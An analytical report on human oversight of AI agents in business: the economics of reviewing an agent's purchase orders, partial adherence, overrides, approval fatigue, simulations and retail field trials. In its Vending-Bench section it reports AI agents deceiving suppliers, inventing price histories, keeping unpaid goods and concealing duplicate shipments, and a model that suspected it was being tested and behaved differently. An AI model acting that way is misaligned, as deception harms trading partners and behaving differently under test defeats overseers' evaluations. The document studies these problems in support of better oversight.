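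Reviewing only the riskier orders can help more than reviewing all of them. Suppose the firm can identify 200 of the 1,000 orders, perhaps those for new products, in which the agent is wrong 15% of the time. In the other 800 it is wrong 2.5% of the time, so the overall rate is still 5%. If the buyer who corrects half of the mistakes reviews every order, the firm gains €625 on each risky order and loses €12.50 on each of the others. Reviewing only the risky orders gains €125,000, more than reviewing all of them, and takes a fifth of the time.

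Whether a review is worth having also depends on the number of requests. At half an hour each, a buyer can review 16 orders in an eight-hour day. If an agent sends 160, she has three minutes for each. The cost of a review falls to €4, but the review is worth that only if she can catch about 20% of the mistakes in three minutes, assuming she rejects no more of the right recommendations than before. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) relates this problem to the "span of control", the limit on how much one manager can supervise, and stresses the need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

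### What the test leaves out

Like any count of errors, the test works only for decisions with a known right answer. Even for those decisions, it omits several reasons to involve a manager.

A firm may want a person to be responsible for a decision whether or not that person improves it. But naming an approver may achieve little. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash than those who had one.

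A manager's review can also make a decision more legitimate. Employees may accept the closure of their branch if the decision comes from a director who has heard their case, but reject it if it comes from a program using the same figures. Some laws require human involvement for related reasons. A firm can't easily put a monetary value on such acceptance, but it would be a mistake to treat it as worthless.

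Review also helps the firm estimate p, which it needs to apply the test. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority continuously as evidence about it accumulates. But how much a firm learns from review depends on how well the reviewer detects mistakes. If 5% of orders are wrong and the buyer detects half of the mistakes, she has a 28% chance of finding none in 50 orders. A firm that took this as proof that the agent was reliable would widen the agent's authority too soon.

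Finally, an average can hide rare large losses. Suppose one order in 10,000 contains an absurd quantity that would cost the firm €2 million. A buyer who catches only 15% of ordinary mistakes might catch half of these, because they are obvious. Catching them is worth an average of €100 per order, which turns her €60 loss into a €40 gain. The firm might have no record of such a mistake, since the chance of seeing none in 10,000 orders is about 37%. If a €2 million loss would bankrupt the firm, the expected value understates the danger. A quantity limit in the purchasing software would stop many of these orders more cheaply than a buyer could, but only the kinds someone had anticipated.

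### When managers follow advice only in part

The test treats each decision separately. In a plan, one step may make sense only if a later step follows, so a manager who takes some of the advice can do worse than one who takes none.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this with an adherence level θ, the share of the time that a person follows the recommendation. The rest of the time, the person falls back on existing practice:

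what happens = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × existing practice.

Their simplest example has two steps, and it is applied here to the wholesaler with the amounts scaled to euros. The buyer normally uses a nearby supplier and earns €500 on a product. The agent finds a plan worth €550, in which the buyer switches to a cheaper supplier abroad and then reorders earlier than usual because delivery takes longer. A buyer who switches but reorders at the usual time runs out of stock and loses €450.

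If the buyer follows each recommendation 90% of the time, the expected result is

0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 550 − 0.1 × 450) = €455,

which is less than the €500 the firm earned before it had an agent. At 50% adherence, the result is €275. The advice only beats the old practice if the buyer follows it more than 95% of the time. For a buyer who follows it 90% of the time, the best advice is to stay with the nearby supplier, even though the other plan is better. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large at any adherence level between zero and one. They also show how to compute the best advice for a given level, which never does worse than existing practice as long as the model and the estimate of θ are correct.

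The size of the problem depends on what people do when they ignore the advice. In a simulation of a machine that wears out, the ideal plan was to repair it before it broke. When the operators' habit was never to repair it, recommending the ideal plan earned up to 13.34% less than better-suited advice would have. There was no loss when they followed at least 88% of the recommendations. When their habit was to repair the machine after it broke, the loss was around 0.5% or less if they followed at least 35% of the recommendations, and reached 4.01% if they followed fewer. For a sequence of decisions that don't affect each other, such as one-off purchases, the ideal plan is always the best advice.

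Continuous monitoring doesn't solve this, because the system in the model already sees the current situation before each recommendation. Its error is to assume that people will follow its next recommendation too. An agent that logs overrides could estimate θ from them and plan accordingly. But it would then sometimes recommend its second-ranked plan because it expects the manager not to see the first one through. A manager who doesn't know this can't dispute the expectation. If the agent showed both plans and explained why it prefers the less ambitious one, the choice would stay with the manager.

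Partial adherence can also help when the agent's plan and existing practice are both flawed. A mixture can outperform either, since each may avoid some of the other's mistakes. A related theory covers when this is likely.

### When human knowledge should limit an algorithm

Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study a simple form of override in which a manager sets a cap and the firm uses the algorithm's figure or the cap, whichever is lower. In their example, pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon for petrol. The station manager believes the price can't exceed $5.00, because the station around the corner charges $4.80, and so charges $5.00 but would have accepted any recommendation below that.

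Their first result favours the algorithm. If its decisions keep improving with more data and the manager's rule does not, then with enough data the cap usually brings no benefit. A high recommendation may reflect rising demand that the manager has missed. They then identify three situations in which a cap can help even with plenty of data:

- The algorithm lacks knowledge of the market. If it has no data on competitors' prices, matching a nearby rival whose price is sensible can improve on its recommendation.
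- The algorithm uses the wrong model. It may assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. A manager who just looks up which past price earned the most makes no such assumption.
- The data contain errors. A rule of thumb changes little when someone enters a week's sales twice, while the algorithm's estimate may change a lot.

Chen and colleagues work out these cases for linear regression, a basic statistical method, so the exact conditions may differ for an agent built on a language model. The reasoning still gives a manager specific questions to ask, which are more useful than general suspicion. A buyer who thinks an order is too large can ask whether the agent knows about the rival's new shop, whether its model fits this product and whether the sales figures are right. If the answer to all three is yes, her discomfort is weak evidence against the order. Caps of this kind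 also need revision, because a $5.00 limit that made sense last year will block good decisions once wholesale fuel costs have risen.

### Conditions for effective oversight

A manager who knows something the agent doesn't can still fail to use it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight by what they take to be its main purpose, reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to the wholesaler's buyer.

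| Condition | What the buyer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change or stop the order | The lorry has left, or the firm ignores cancellations by default |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the order, its risks and the possible remedies | The summary omits that the forecast rests on one good week |
| Self-control | The freedom to choose an action and the attention to carry it out | Hours of routine approvals have worn down her concentration |
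| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent bad orders | Her bonus depends on quick approvals |

How much power an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas a university committee that receives AI recommendations on applicants may only need to be able to disregard them and report problems. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence. Epistemic access doesn't require perfect knowledge, only enough to reduce the risk.

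They also argue that the first three conditions together are sufficient for moral responsibility. If the firm gives the buyer a summary from which nobody could have spotted the mistake, she can't prevent it and doesn't deserve the blame. A firm therefore can't make a buyer accountable just by adding her name to the approval form.

Heil reports a shorter list from Foss, consisting of expertise, independence of judgement and effective authority, which includes time, information and freedom from pressure to approve. Independence needs separate attention because even a diligent reviewer may start from the agent's assumptions. At a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot, Heil saw participants check that the sources behind an answer existed, but not whether anyone had updated them in 2026, and nobody had. The participants had the power to reject the answer and could have looked up the dates, but they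 limited their checks to what was in the answer.

A firm can use these lists to decide what to look for, but not to predict how many mistakes a given manager will catch. It is also easier to install a cancel button than to secure the right intentions, which depend on the whole job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes those intentions more likely, but that design may not stop someone with a conflicting interest. Expertise and attention can also fade after the firm has appointed a suitable person.

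### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Automation takes over people's routine work but leaves them responsible when something unusual happens. By then they may have lost the practice and situational awareness needed to intervene. Better automation makes this worse because it gives people fewer chances to intervene.

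The agent's error rate (p) and the buyer's detection rate (d) can fall together. If the error rate drops from 5% to 3% and the buyer corrects half of the mistakes, her review still gains the firm €13 per order. If her detection rate then slips to 40%, review loses the firm €17 per order. At an error rate of 0.2%, a buyer who checks 20 orders a day would see an average of one mistake every 25 working days, which would give her little practice at recognising them.

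Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) extends the argument to AI agents: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can read them, and it frequently asks for approval. Users grow tired and stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, they also spend less time looking for evidence and comparing explanations, and they lose track of what it is doing. They then lack the skill and current knowledge to judge its next request.

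Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. The steps are plausible, but the paper presents the loop as a risk and doesn't show it happening in a working product.

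The paper's evidence on skill varies in strength. The evidence that people take shortcuts is fairly direct. Studies found that people took ChatGPT's fluent style or its citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other research on sustained AI use reports weaker critical thinking and the loss of practised skills. The paper also cites initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the measurements were taken while they were writing, so they don't show a permanent loss of ability.

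Much of this research concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, so it is weaker evidence that managers will get worse at approving an agent's decisions after years of doing so. Establishing that would take a long study of managers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) uses a hypothetical lawyer to show how the skill could fade. After two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none, the lawyer may no longer notice when a draft leaves out something important. New staff are a greater concern because they may never acquire the skill. Foss asks how junior analysts will learn to compare methods if they routinely accept an AI's choice, and he thinks the answer depends on how firms organise the work.

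### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose using several kinds of measure together, because they don't expect any single one to be enough. Some make the manager think at the moment of decision. She might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Others save her attention for the decisions that need it. Software can check whatever requires no judgement, and the agent can present related actions as one batch, so she assesses a week's orders together instead of approving forty separate lines.

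A third group measures the review itself. A firm can track whether managers approve faster while the work gets harder, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It can also plant known errors, called canaries, in the agent's output, count how many the reviewer finds, and remove the rest before anyone acts on them. The share found is a direct estimate of d, but a small sample makes this estimate imprecise. A buyer who catches 6 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 30%, just above the break-even point in the example, but her true rate could plausibly lie between about 12% and 54%. Canaries also don't show how often she rejects good recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

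The remaining proposals concern how the job is organised. Managers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks, and rotate between kinds of work. They wouldn't approve actions when they benefit from the approval, and the firm would drop targets that reward volume. These measures have the advantage of not relying on managers to notice their own fatigue.

Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's answer is a popular remedy, but it failed in a randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine* that Neely (2026) describes in *A human in the loop is not a control*. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. Physicians who formed a view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they scored 52%, against 65% for the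 other group. Writing down a first guess may not help a person who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The trial tested only one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI's failure was more abrupt than most workplaces will see. The result is still a reason for firms to test the measure on their own decisions before relying on it.

### When to delegate instead

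Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better explanations and logs would help. They agree, but point out that these too require a reader with skill and attention. The third is that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary. They reject this because it depends on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

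A stronger reply accepts everything they say about human limits and concludes that managers should review less. Foss himself holds that AI may handle some decisions better without a person. The test gives the same answer for the buyer who catches 15% of mistakes, because the firm would save €60 per order by letting the agent act within fixed limits and checking a sample afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats such auditing after the event as one of three main oversight practices, alongside real-time monitoring and steering. Auditing suits frequent, low-value orders that the firm can cancel or resell, but it would come too late for an irreversible decision. Even if the agent makes fewer mistakes, that doesn't justify letting it choose the firm's aims, such as how much profit to give up for steadier employment.

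Delegation has a long-term drawback that the test leaves out. In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas Smith considers the case in which a machine's advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgement. Following such advice is often rational each time, but over a career it may erode the abilities that meaningful human control requires.

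A firm can pay to maintain the buyer's skill by having her place some orders without the agent. Suppose she places 100 of every 1,000 orders this way and gets 8% of them wrong, against the agent's 5%. The three extra mistakes cost €30,000. If the practice keeps her detection rate at 50%, her review of the other 900 orders gains €103,500, so the firm is €73,500 better off than with no review, before counting the time she spends on her own orders. If her detection rate falls to 15% anyway, the practice is wasted and the firm should delegate these orders to the agent. It may still want a few people who can place them by hand in case the agent fails.

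Smith also points to institutions that require a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. Such a rule biases managers towards agreeing with the agent, because they have to write a memo to depart from its recommendation but only click a button to approve it. A firm can reduce this bias by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

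## Simulations and field trials: how revised plans perform and whether managers improve them

Whether a manager should review an agent's plans depends on how good the plans are and whether her changes improve them. Simulations can measure both because researchers can run several plans against the same demand, whereas a firm that orders 164 units never learns what it would have earned with 100. Field trials instead assign similar products to different systems and compare the average results, which are less exact but closer to ordinary business.

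### Stock ordering when demand shifts

Baek and colleagues tested their ordering agent on 1,320 simulated cases, each covering one product over about 50 periods. The researchers invented the demand for 720 of them, using ten patterns such as stable demand, a sudden rise, a slow decline and a temporary spike. The other 600 use H&M's weekly sales of 200 products in 2019. Delivery is immediate, takes four periods or is unreliable. With unreliable delivery, an order is equally likely to arrive after one period, two periods, three periods or never, and nobody tells the planner if it has gone missing.

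They compared four ways of setting the order. In the first, an ordering formula similar to the wholesaler's sets it alone. In the second, a language model sets it alone. In the third, the formula recommends an order and the model decides. In the fourth, the model estimates demand and delivery times, and the formula uses those estimates to calculate the order.

The score is the profit earned divided by the profit from meeting all demand with no stock left over, so even an excellent plan scores below 1. A plan that loses money scores zero, however large the loss. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

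| Cases | Formula alone | Model alone | Formula advises, model decides | Model forecasts, formula decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,320 | 0.445 | 0.494 | **0.538** | 0.501 |
| Unreliable delivery | 0.154 | 0.353 | **0.385** | 0.218 |
| Reliable delivery: | | | | |
| Stable demand | **0.802** | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Sudden rise | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | **0.800** |
| Sudden fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | **0.656** |
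| Rising trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | **0.791** |
| Falling trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.600 | **0.657** |
| H&M sales | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | **0.537** |

Over all cases, the model with the formula's advice earned 21% more than the formula alone, well outside the margin of error of about 0.02. Much of that lead comes from the cases with unreliable delivery, where the model often detected lost orders that the formula kept counting. In the 880 cases with reliable delivery, the same arrangement earned only about 4% more than the formula. The best arrangement in those cases, in which the model forecasts and the formula does the arithmetic, earned about 7% more. A firm whose suppliers rarely lose an order should expect a gain closer to 4–7%.

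The model helped most when demand moved clearly in one direction. When demand was stable, it treated noise as a shift, as in the 145-unit period described earlier, and this lowered profits. The formula alone also did best when demand followed regular cycles, changed in variability or shifted several times in succession.

The formula was a weak benchmark when demand shifted because it gives every past period the same weight. If demand doubles from 100 to 200 after 20 periods, the formula still forecasts only 133 ten periods later, whereas exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 would forecast 197. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that better statistical methods exist, but argue that each needs its own tuning and that no standard method handles all ten patterns. The results therefore show that a language model can improve on a simple formula, but don't establish whether it can outperform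 a firm's well-tuned forecasting software.

The model's orders also responded little to the firm's costs. When a missed sale costs 19 times as much as storing a unit for one period, a planner should hold much more stock than when the two cost the same. The formula had stock left over in 47% of periods when the costs were equal and in 60% when missed sales were more expensive. For the model alone, the figures were 74% and 76%. A manager who tries to change the agent's priorities by editing the costs in its instructions may therefore see almost no change in its orders. Leaving the final calculation to the formula restored most of the response to costs, with leftover stock in 59% and 69% of periods.

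The two combinations also came first and second with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, all three arrangements that used the model scored about 0.46, barely above the formula's 0.445. Newer models have overtaken all three models tested, so the exact scores are out of date. The division of labour between forecasting and arithmetic is likely to last longer, because the formula's arithmetic is already exact.

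### What people added

Baek and colleagues then had 69 people play the ordering game in a classroom. Each played three games based on real sales data, with a different, randomly assigned arrangement each time. Some players ran out of time, which left 187 completed games out of a possible 207.

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Model, with the formula's advice | 0.482 ± 0.007 |
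| Model, with the formula's advice and a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 ± 0.018 |
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 ± 0.025 |
| Person, with the formula's and the model's advice | 0.534 ± 0.020 |

People who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before deciding did best, outperforming both the model working alone and people who had only the formula's advice. The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

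The benefit of involving a person depended on her role in the process. When the model placed the orders and the person could only send it written guidance every four periods, which resembles having a human on the loop, the score was no better than the model's own. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models or more frequent guidance could narrow the gap between the arrangements.

An average gain doesn't prove that anyone worked better with the model than person and model could separately. Weak players might copy the model while strong players ignore it, which would raise the average although nobody outperformed the better of the two. The researchers therefore define a person's gain as

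gain = score with the model − the higher of (the person's score without the model, the model's score alone).

Nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so the researchers couldn't calculate any individual's gain, but they could calculate the smallest share of people who must have gained. For example, if the higher of the two separate scores is 0.5 or less for 70% of people, but only 20% of those who work with the model score that low, at least 50% must have gained. In the three games, this minimum was 60%, 30% and 36%. The two lower figures are weak evidence because each rests on groups of about 20 people, in which a difference of 15 percentage points could easily appear by chance, and because the average gain was clearly above zero only in the first game.

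Players departed from the model's advice most often just after a jump in demand. They ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. In the game with lost orders, they raised the model's quantities in the later periods because the model sometimes missed a lost order and followed the formula. The same kind of reasoning makes the model useful, but people helped because they didn't make the same mistakes as the model at the same moments.

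These players managed one product at a time, could see the model's reasoning, and had little else to do. A buyer with 1,000 products can't give each order that much attention. The players also had nothing at stake beyond their score and didn't have to defend their orders to a supplier or a boss. The game shows that human judgement can improve an agent's plan under good conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens in a busy purchasing department.

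### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep a small business going. In this first version of the test, the agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees for a vending machine. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot what they had ordered. Others got stuck in long loops of irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. The collapses didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

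The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after one simulated year. On the September 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074) over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094). Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, though the difference is within the margin of error, so a firm can't assume that upgrading its model will improve its plans.

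According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. The best agent made about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is not based on scores from human players, so it shows how much plans could improve but not that a typical manager would do better.

The bank balance also includes money gained dishonestly. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in late September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories for negotiations and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. A manager who saw only the margins would have rated these plans highly, so such measures can't replace a check on how the agent got the result.

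### What simulations leave out

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 and suspected throughout the year that it was being tested. It recalled from the benchmark's paper how the simulation generates demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customer complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score may reflect these suspicions as well as its ability to run a business, and the balance doesn't show how much each contributed.

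The stock-ordering simulation is simpler, which makes its results easier to interpret but leaves out much of a buyer's work. Changing an order costs nothing, so an agent isn't penalised for unstable plans, such as alternating between large and small orders. The planner also learns the full demand even when the shelves are empty. A real buyer whose shop sells out of 100 units can't tell whether customers wanted 101 or 160, and so will be slower to detect a rise in demand, one of the situations where the language model helped. The simulation also leaves out contact with suppliers, whom a real buyer would telephone about an overdue order.

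Andon Labs has since moved from simulated businesses to real ones. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, largely because it spent so little. A funeral-programme business listed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* made two sales and lost $503.

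The trial is weak evidence about decision support because most new businesses would lose money in their first three days, and finding customers for a new product is a different task from revising an established firm's plans. It does show that ranking agents by short-term profit can reward one for doing almost nothing, which matters to any firm that compares agents over a few weeks.

### Trials in working firms

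Two large retailers have tested newer planning systems in their normal operations, with real customers. Neither system is a language-model agent, but both recompute plans as conditions change.

Zhao and colleagues tested a stock-ordering model at JD.com from 1 to 30 September 2025. They had first trained it to imitate the orders of a mathematical planning model, then to improve on them by trial and error. In the test, it handled ordering for 331 snack products, or 3,899 combinations of product and warehouse. Compared with similar products that stayed on JD.com's existing software, stock fell by 5.27 days' worth and storage costs fell by 29.95%, while the share of days on which products were in stock rose by 2.29 percentage points. This is unusual because a retailer normally has to hold more stock to run out less often.

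JD.com's managers selected the products and favoured those with a high automation rate, meaning that staff usually adopted the software's orders unchanged. This was meant to keep human intervention from blurring the comparison, but the results may not hold for products whose orders staff often change, perhaps because the software handles those products badly.

The researchers chose comparison products with similar demand and stock turnover, but the groups could still have differed in other ways, and a second comparison suggests that they did. When the researchers measured how each group had changed since September 2024, the new model's advantage fell to 4.07 days for stock, 18.35 percentage points for storage costs and 0.47 points for availability. Most of the availability gap had apparently existed before the new model took over.

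Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, so readers can't judge how much is due to chance. They also couldn't measure sales lost when a product ran out, so the effect on total cost is unknown. In a simulation on past data covering a wider range of snacks, the same model reduced stock by 1.73 days and total costs by 9.68% compared with the existing software. The real saving may well be closer to these smaller numbers.

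Zalando's tests of its discount tool have a stronger design. Birr and colleagues ran 23 tests in twelve European markets between October 2023 and October 2024, covering 6.2 million articles. They randomly divided the articles in each test into two equal groups, keeping similar articles together so that customers would be less likely to switch between groups. One group received the new tool's discounts, while the other kept the previous process, in which staff manually adjusted an older system's discounts.

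| Outcome | Average change with the new tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | +6.00% | +0.79% to +11.03% |
| Revenue | +2.23% | −0.83% to +5.33% |
| Sales after returns | +0.56% | −3.10% to +4.26% |

The tool probably raised profit, though the true gain could be anywhere from under 1% to 11%. Its effects on revenue and sales could be zero. Profit rose by 16.7% in Germany, but a result from one market is less reliable than the average across all of them. The tool also aims to raise profit over the following season, but each test lasted only 4 to 10 days, too short to show whether the discounts did so.

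The tests can't show how much of the 6% gain came from removing human overrides, because the new tool also replaced weekly forecasts with daily ones and made profit an explicit goal, where the old process had aimed at a target average discount. On past data, the daily forecasting model's error was about 22% lower than the weekly model's, so better forecasts alone might account for much of the gain.

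Managers still made decisions with the new tool, but they chose among its plans instead of adjusting individual discounts. This arguably gives them more control over what matters to the firm, provided the plans' predicted results are accurate.

Birr and colleagues simulated the pricing process with two forecasting models that were about equally accurate and differed only in how their training penalised errors. An optimiser used each model to find the most profitable discounts. With the first model, the chosen plan was predicted to earn 7% more revenue than a plan made with perfect forecasts would have earned, but it earned 11% less than that benchmark. With the second, the plan was predicted to earn 8% less than the benchmark and earned 9% less. An optimiser searches for the discounts with the best predicted results, so it tends to select those whose results the forecast overstates. A manager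 comparing plans on a screen can't see this overstatement. A firm should therefore compare the predictions for its chosen plans with what happened, as well as checking the average accuracy of its forecasts.

### When managers' overrides help

The most direct evidence on overrides comes from older systems, and on average it is unfavourable. In a field experiment at a car parts retailer (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, summarised by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet), merchants overrode a planning tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, and their changes reduced profitability by 5.77%. A trial by Liu and colleagues (2022), cited by Chen and colleagues, compared human buyers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba with an ordering algorithm. The algorithm held less stock and ran out less often. However, the trial tested replacing the buyers' decisions and did not test letting buyers correct the algorithm's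 decisions.

Overrides at the car-parts retailer raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on products in decline, a difference that the average hides. This is probably because the software has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. A product in decline has years of data, so the merchant's view adds less. The retailer could have gained from allowing overrides on new products and discouraging them on old ones, without having to judge any merchant's ability.

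Other studies also link useful overrides to information that the system lacks. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied shop managers who often changed an automated system's orders and, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, concluded that this discretion may raise profits because managers know more about their shops. In Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues (2022) found workers packing some orders in smaller boxes than the software recommended. The software had each item's dimensions but no data on whether it could be folded or squashed, which workers can tell by handling it.

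The same workers sometimes chose a larger box than necessary. Sun and colleagues suspect that this saved them packing effort at the company's expense. An override can reflect better information or a different goal, and a record of the change alone isn't enough to tell which. Managers also have goals that differ from the company's. For example, a shop manager who gets the complaints about empty shelves but doesn't pay for unsold stock has a reason to raise every order.

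Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined adjustments to demand forecasts at four companies. Baek and colleagues report that small adjustments in that study tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. This may be because people make large changes only when they have a specific reason, such as a confirmed order, but often make small ones in response to noise or a feeling that the number looks wrong. The effect varied by company and by whether staff adjusted the forecast up or down. A firm shouldn't simply ban small changes, because people might then make bigger ones to get past the limit.

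People can sometimes recognise a faulty recommendation without knowing what caused the fault. Chen and colleagues describe a study of a child-protection hotline where a technical error fed wrong data into a risk-scoring tool. Staff overrode the tool more often when its score was wrong. They were trained to judge such cases directly and had other information about each family, so a buyer who sees only the agent's summary may not spot errors as well.

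Bad overrides can persist because managers get poor feedback on them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a decision-maker learns whether the machine was right only if she acts. For example, a doctor learns whether the machine was right about a suspected tumour only by taking a biopsy. Even a fully rational decision-maker may then keep overruling a machine that is better than she is indefinitely. Similarly, the wholesaler's buyer doesn't learn how well the new products she rejects would have sold.

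### Using what managers know without an override each time

When people keep overriding a system for the same reason, the firm can give the system the missing information so that they don't have to correct it every time. Sun and colleagues identified the orders for which workers were more likely than not to reject the recommended box, and changed the recommendations for those orders. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

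Zhao and colleagues did something similar for a major sales promotion at JD.com. Their model had been trained mostly on ordinary weeks and ordered too little before a surge in demand. The researchers trained it further on a small set of decisions by experts, who stock up heavily before promotions. In a simulation based on data from the event, this raised the saving in total costs over the existing software from 9.9% to 11.2%. The retrained model prevented more shortages, though storage costs rose. Along with information, the experts' decisions gave the model a priority, which was to avoid running out during a promotion, when shortages are especially damaging. If that priority changes, someone has to notice that the model still reflects the old one.

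A firm can also ask managers for the right kind of input. Chen and colleagues note that Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in work on predicting how long operations take, suggest giving an algorithm the expert's adjustment instead of the expert's own forecast. The adjustment isolates what the expert knows beyond the data. In the wholesaler's case, telling the agent about the wedding order is more useful than telling it to "order 100", because the agent can then remove the wedding's 40 units from the sales history and calculate the rest itself.

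None of these override studies involved an agent that explains its plan and can respond to objections, and neither of the two recent company trials compared the new system with and without managers' corrections. The classroom game made that comparison, and people's corrections helped. But the merchants at the car-parts retailer are more like the managers who will use these agents, and their overrides did harm on average. The difference could come from the game's better advice, its easier conditions or the small number of games played, and only a trial at work could show which.

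A firm with enough similar decisions can run such a trial itself. Whenever the buyer overrides an order of modest value, the purchasing system would choose at random between her quantity and the agent's, and later compare the profits. The buyer must agree, since she loses the final say on those orders. The trial also needs many overridden orders. If profits on individual orders typically vary by €500 and her overrides add €50 on average, the firm needs about 1,570 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large retailer collects that many in weeks, but a small wholesaler might need years.

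## Experiments on following an agent's recommendation

Records of overrides show where managers disagreed with a system, but not what they would have chosen if it had recommended something else. Researchers can find this out in an experiment by varying the recommendation at random and keeping the rest of the task the same.

### A recommendation set by coin flip

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic published the trial that Foss cites in his argument about real authority. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Each participant spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its member farms. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity,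 then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a rise of about 3–4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese press report.

The task involved four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
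| Method of comparison | Compare the farms' results, adjusting for differences between them | Compare how each group's results changed over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For example, yield per hectare makes sense when land is scarce, and yield per unit of cost makes sense when money is tight. Weighting farms by production shows the effect on the cooperative's total output, while counting each farm equally shows the effect on a typical member.

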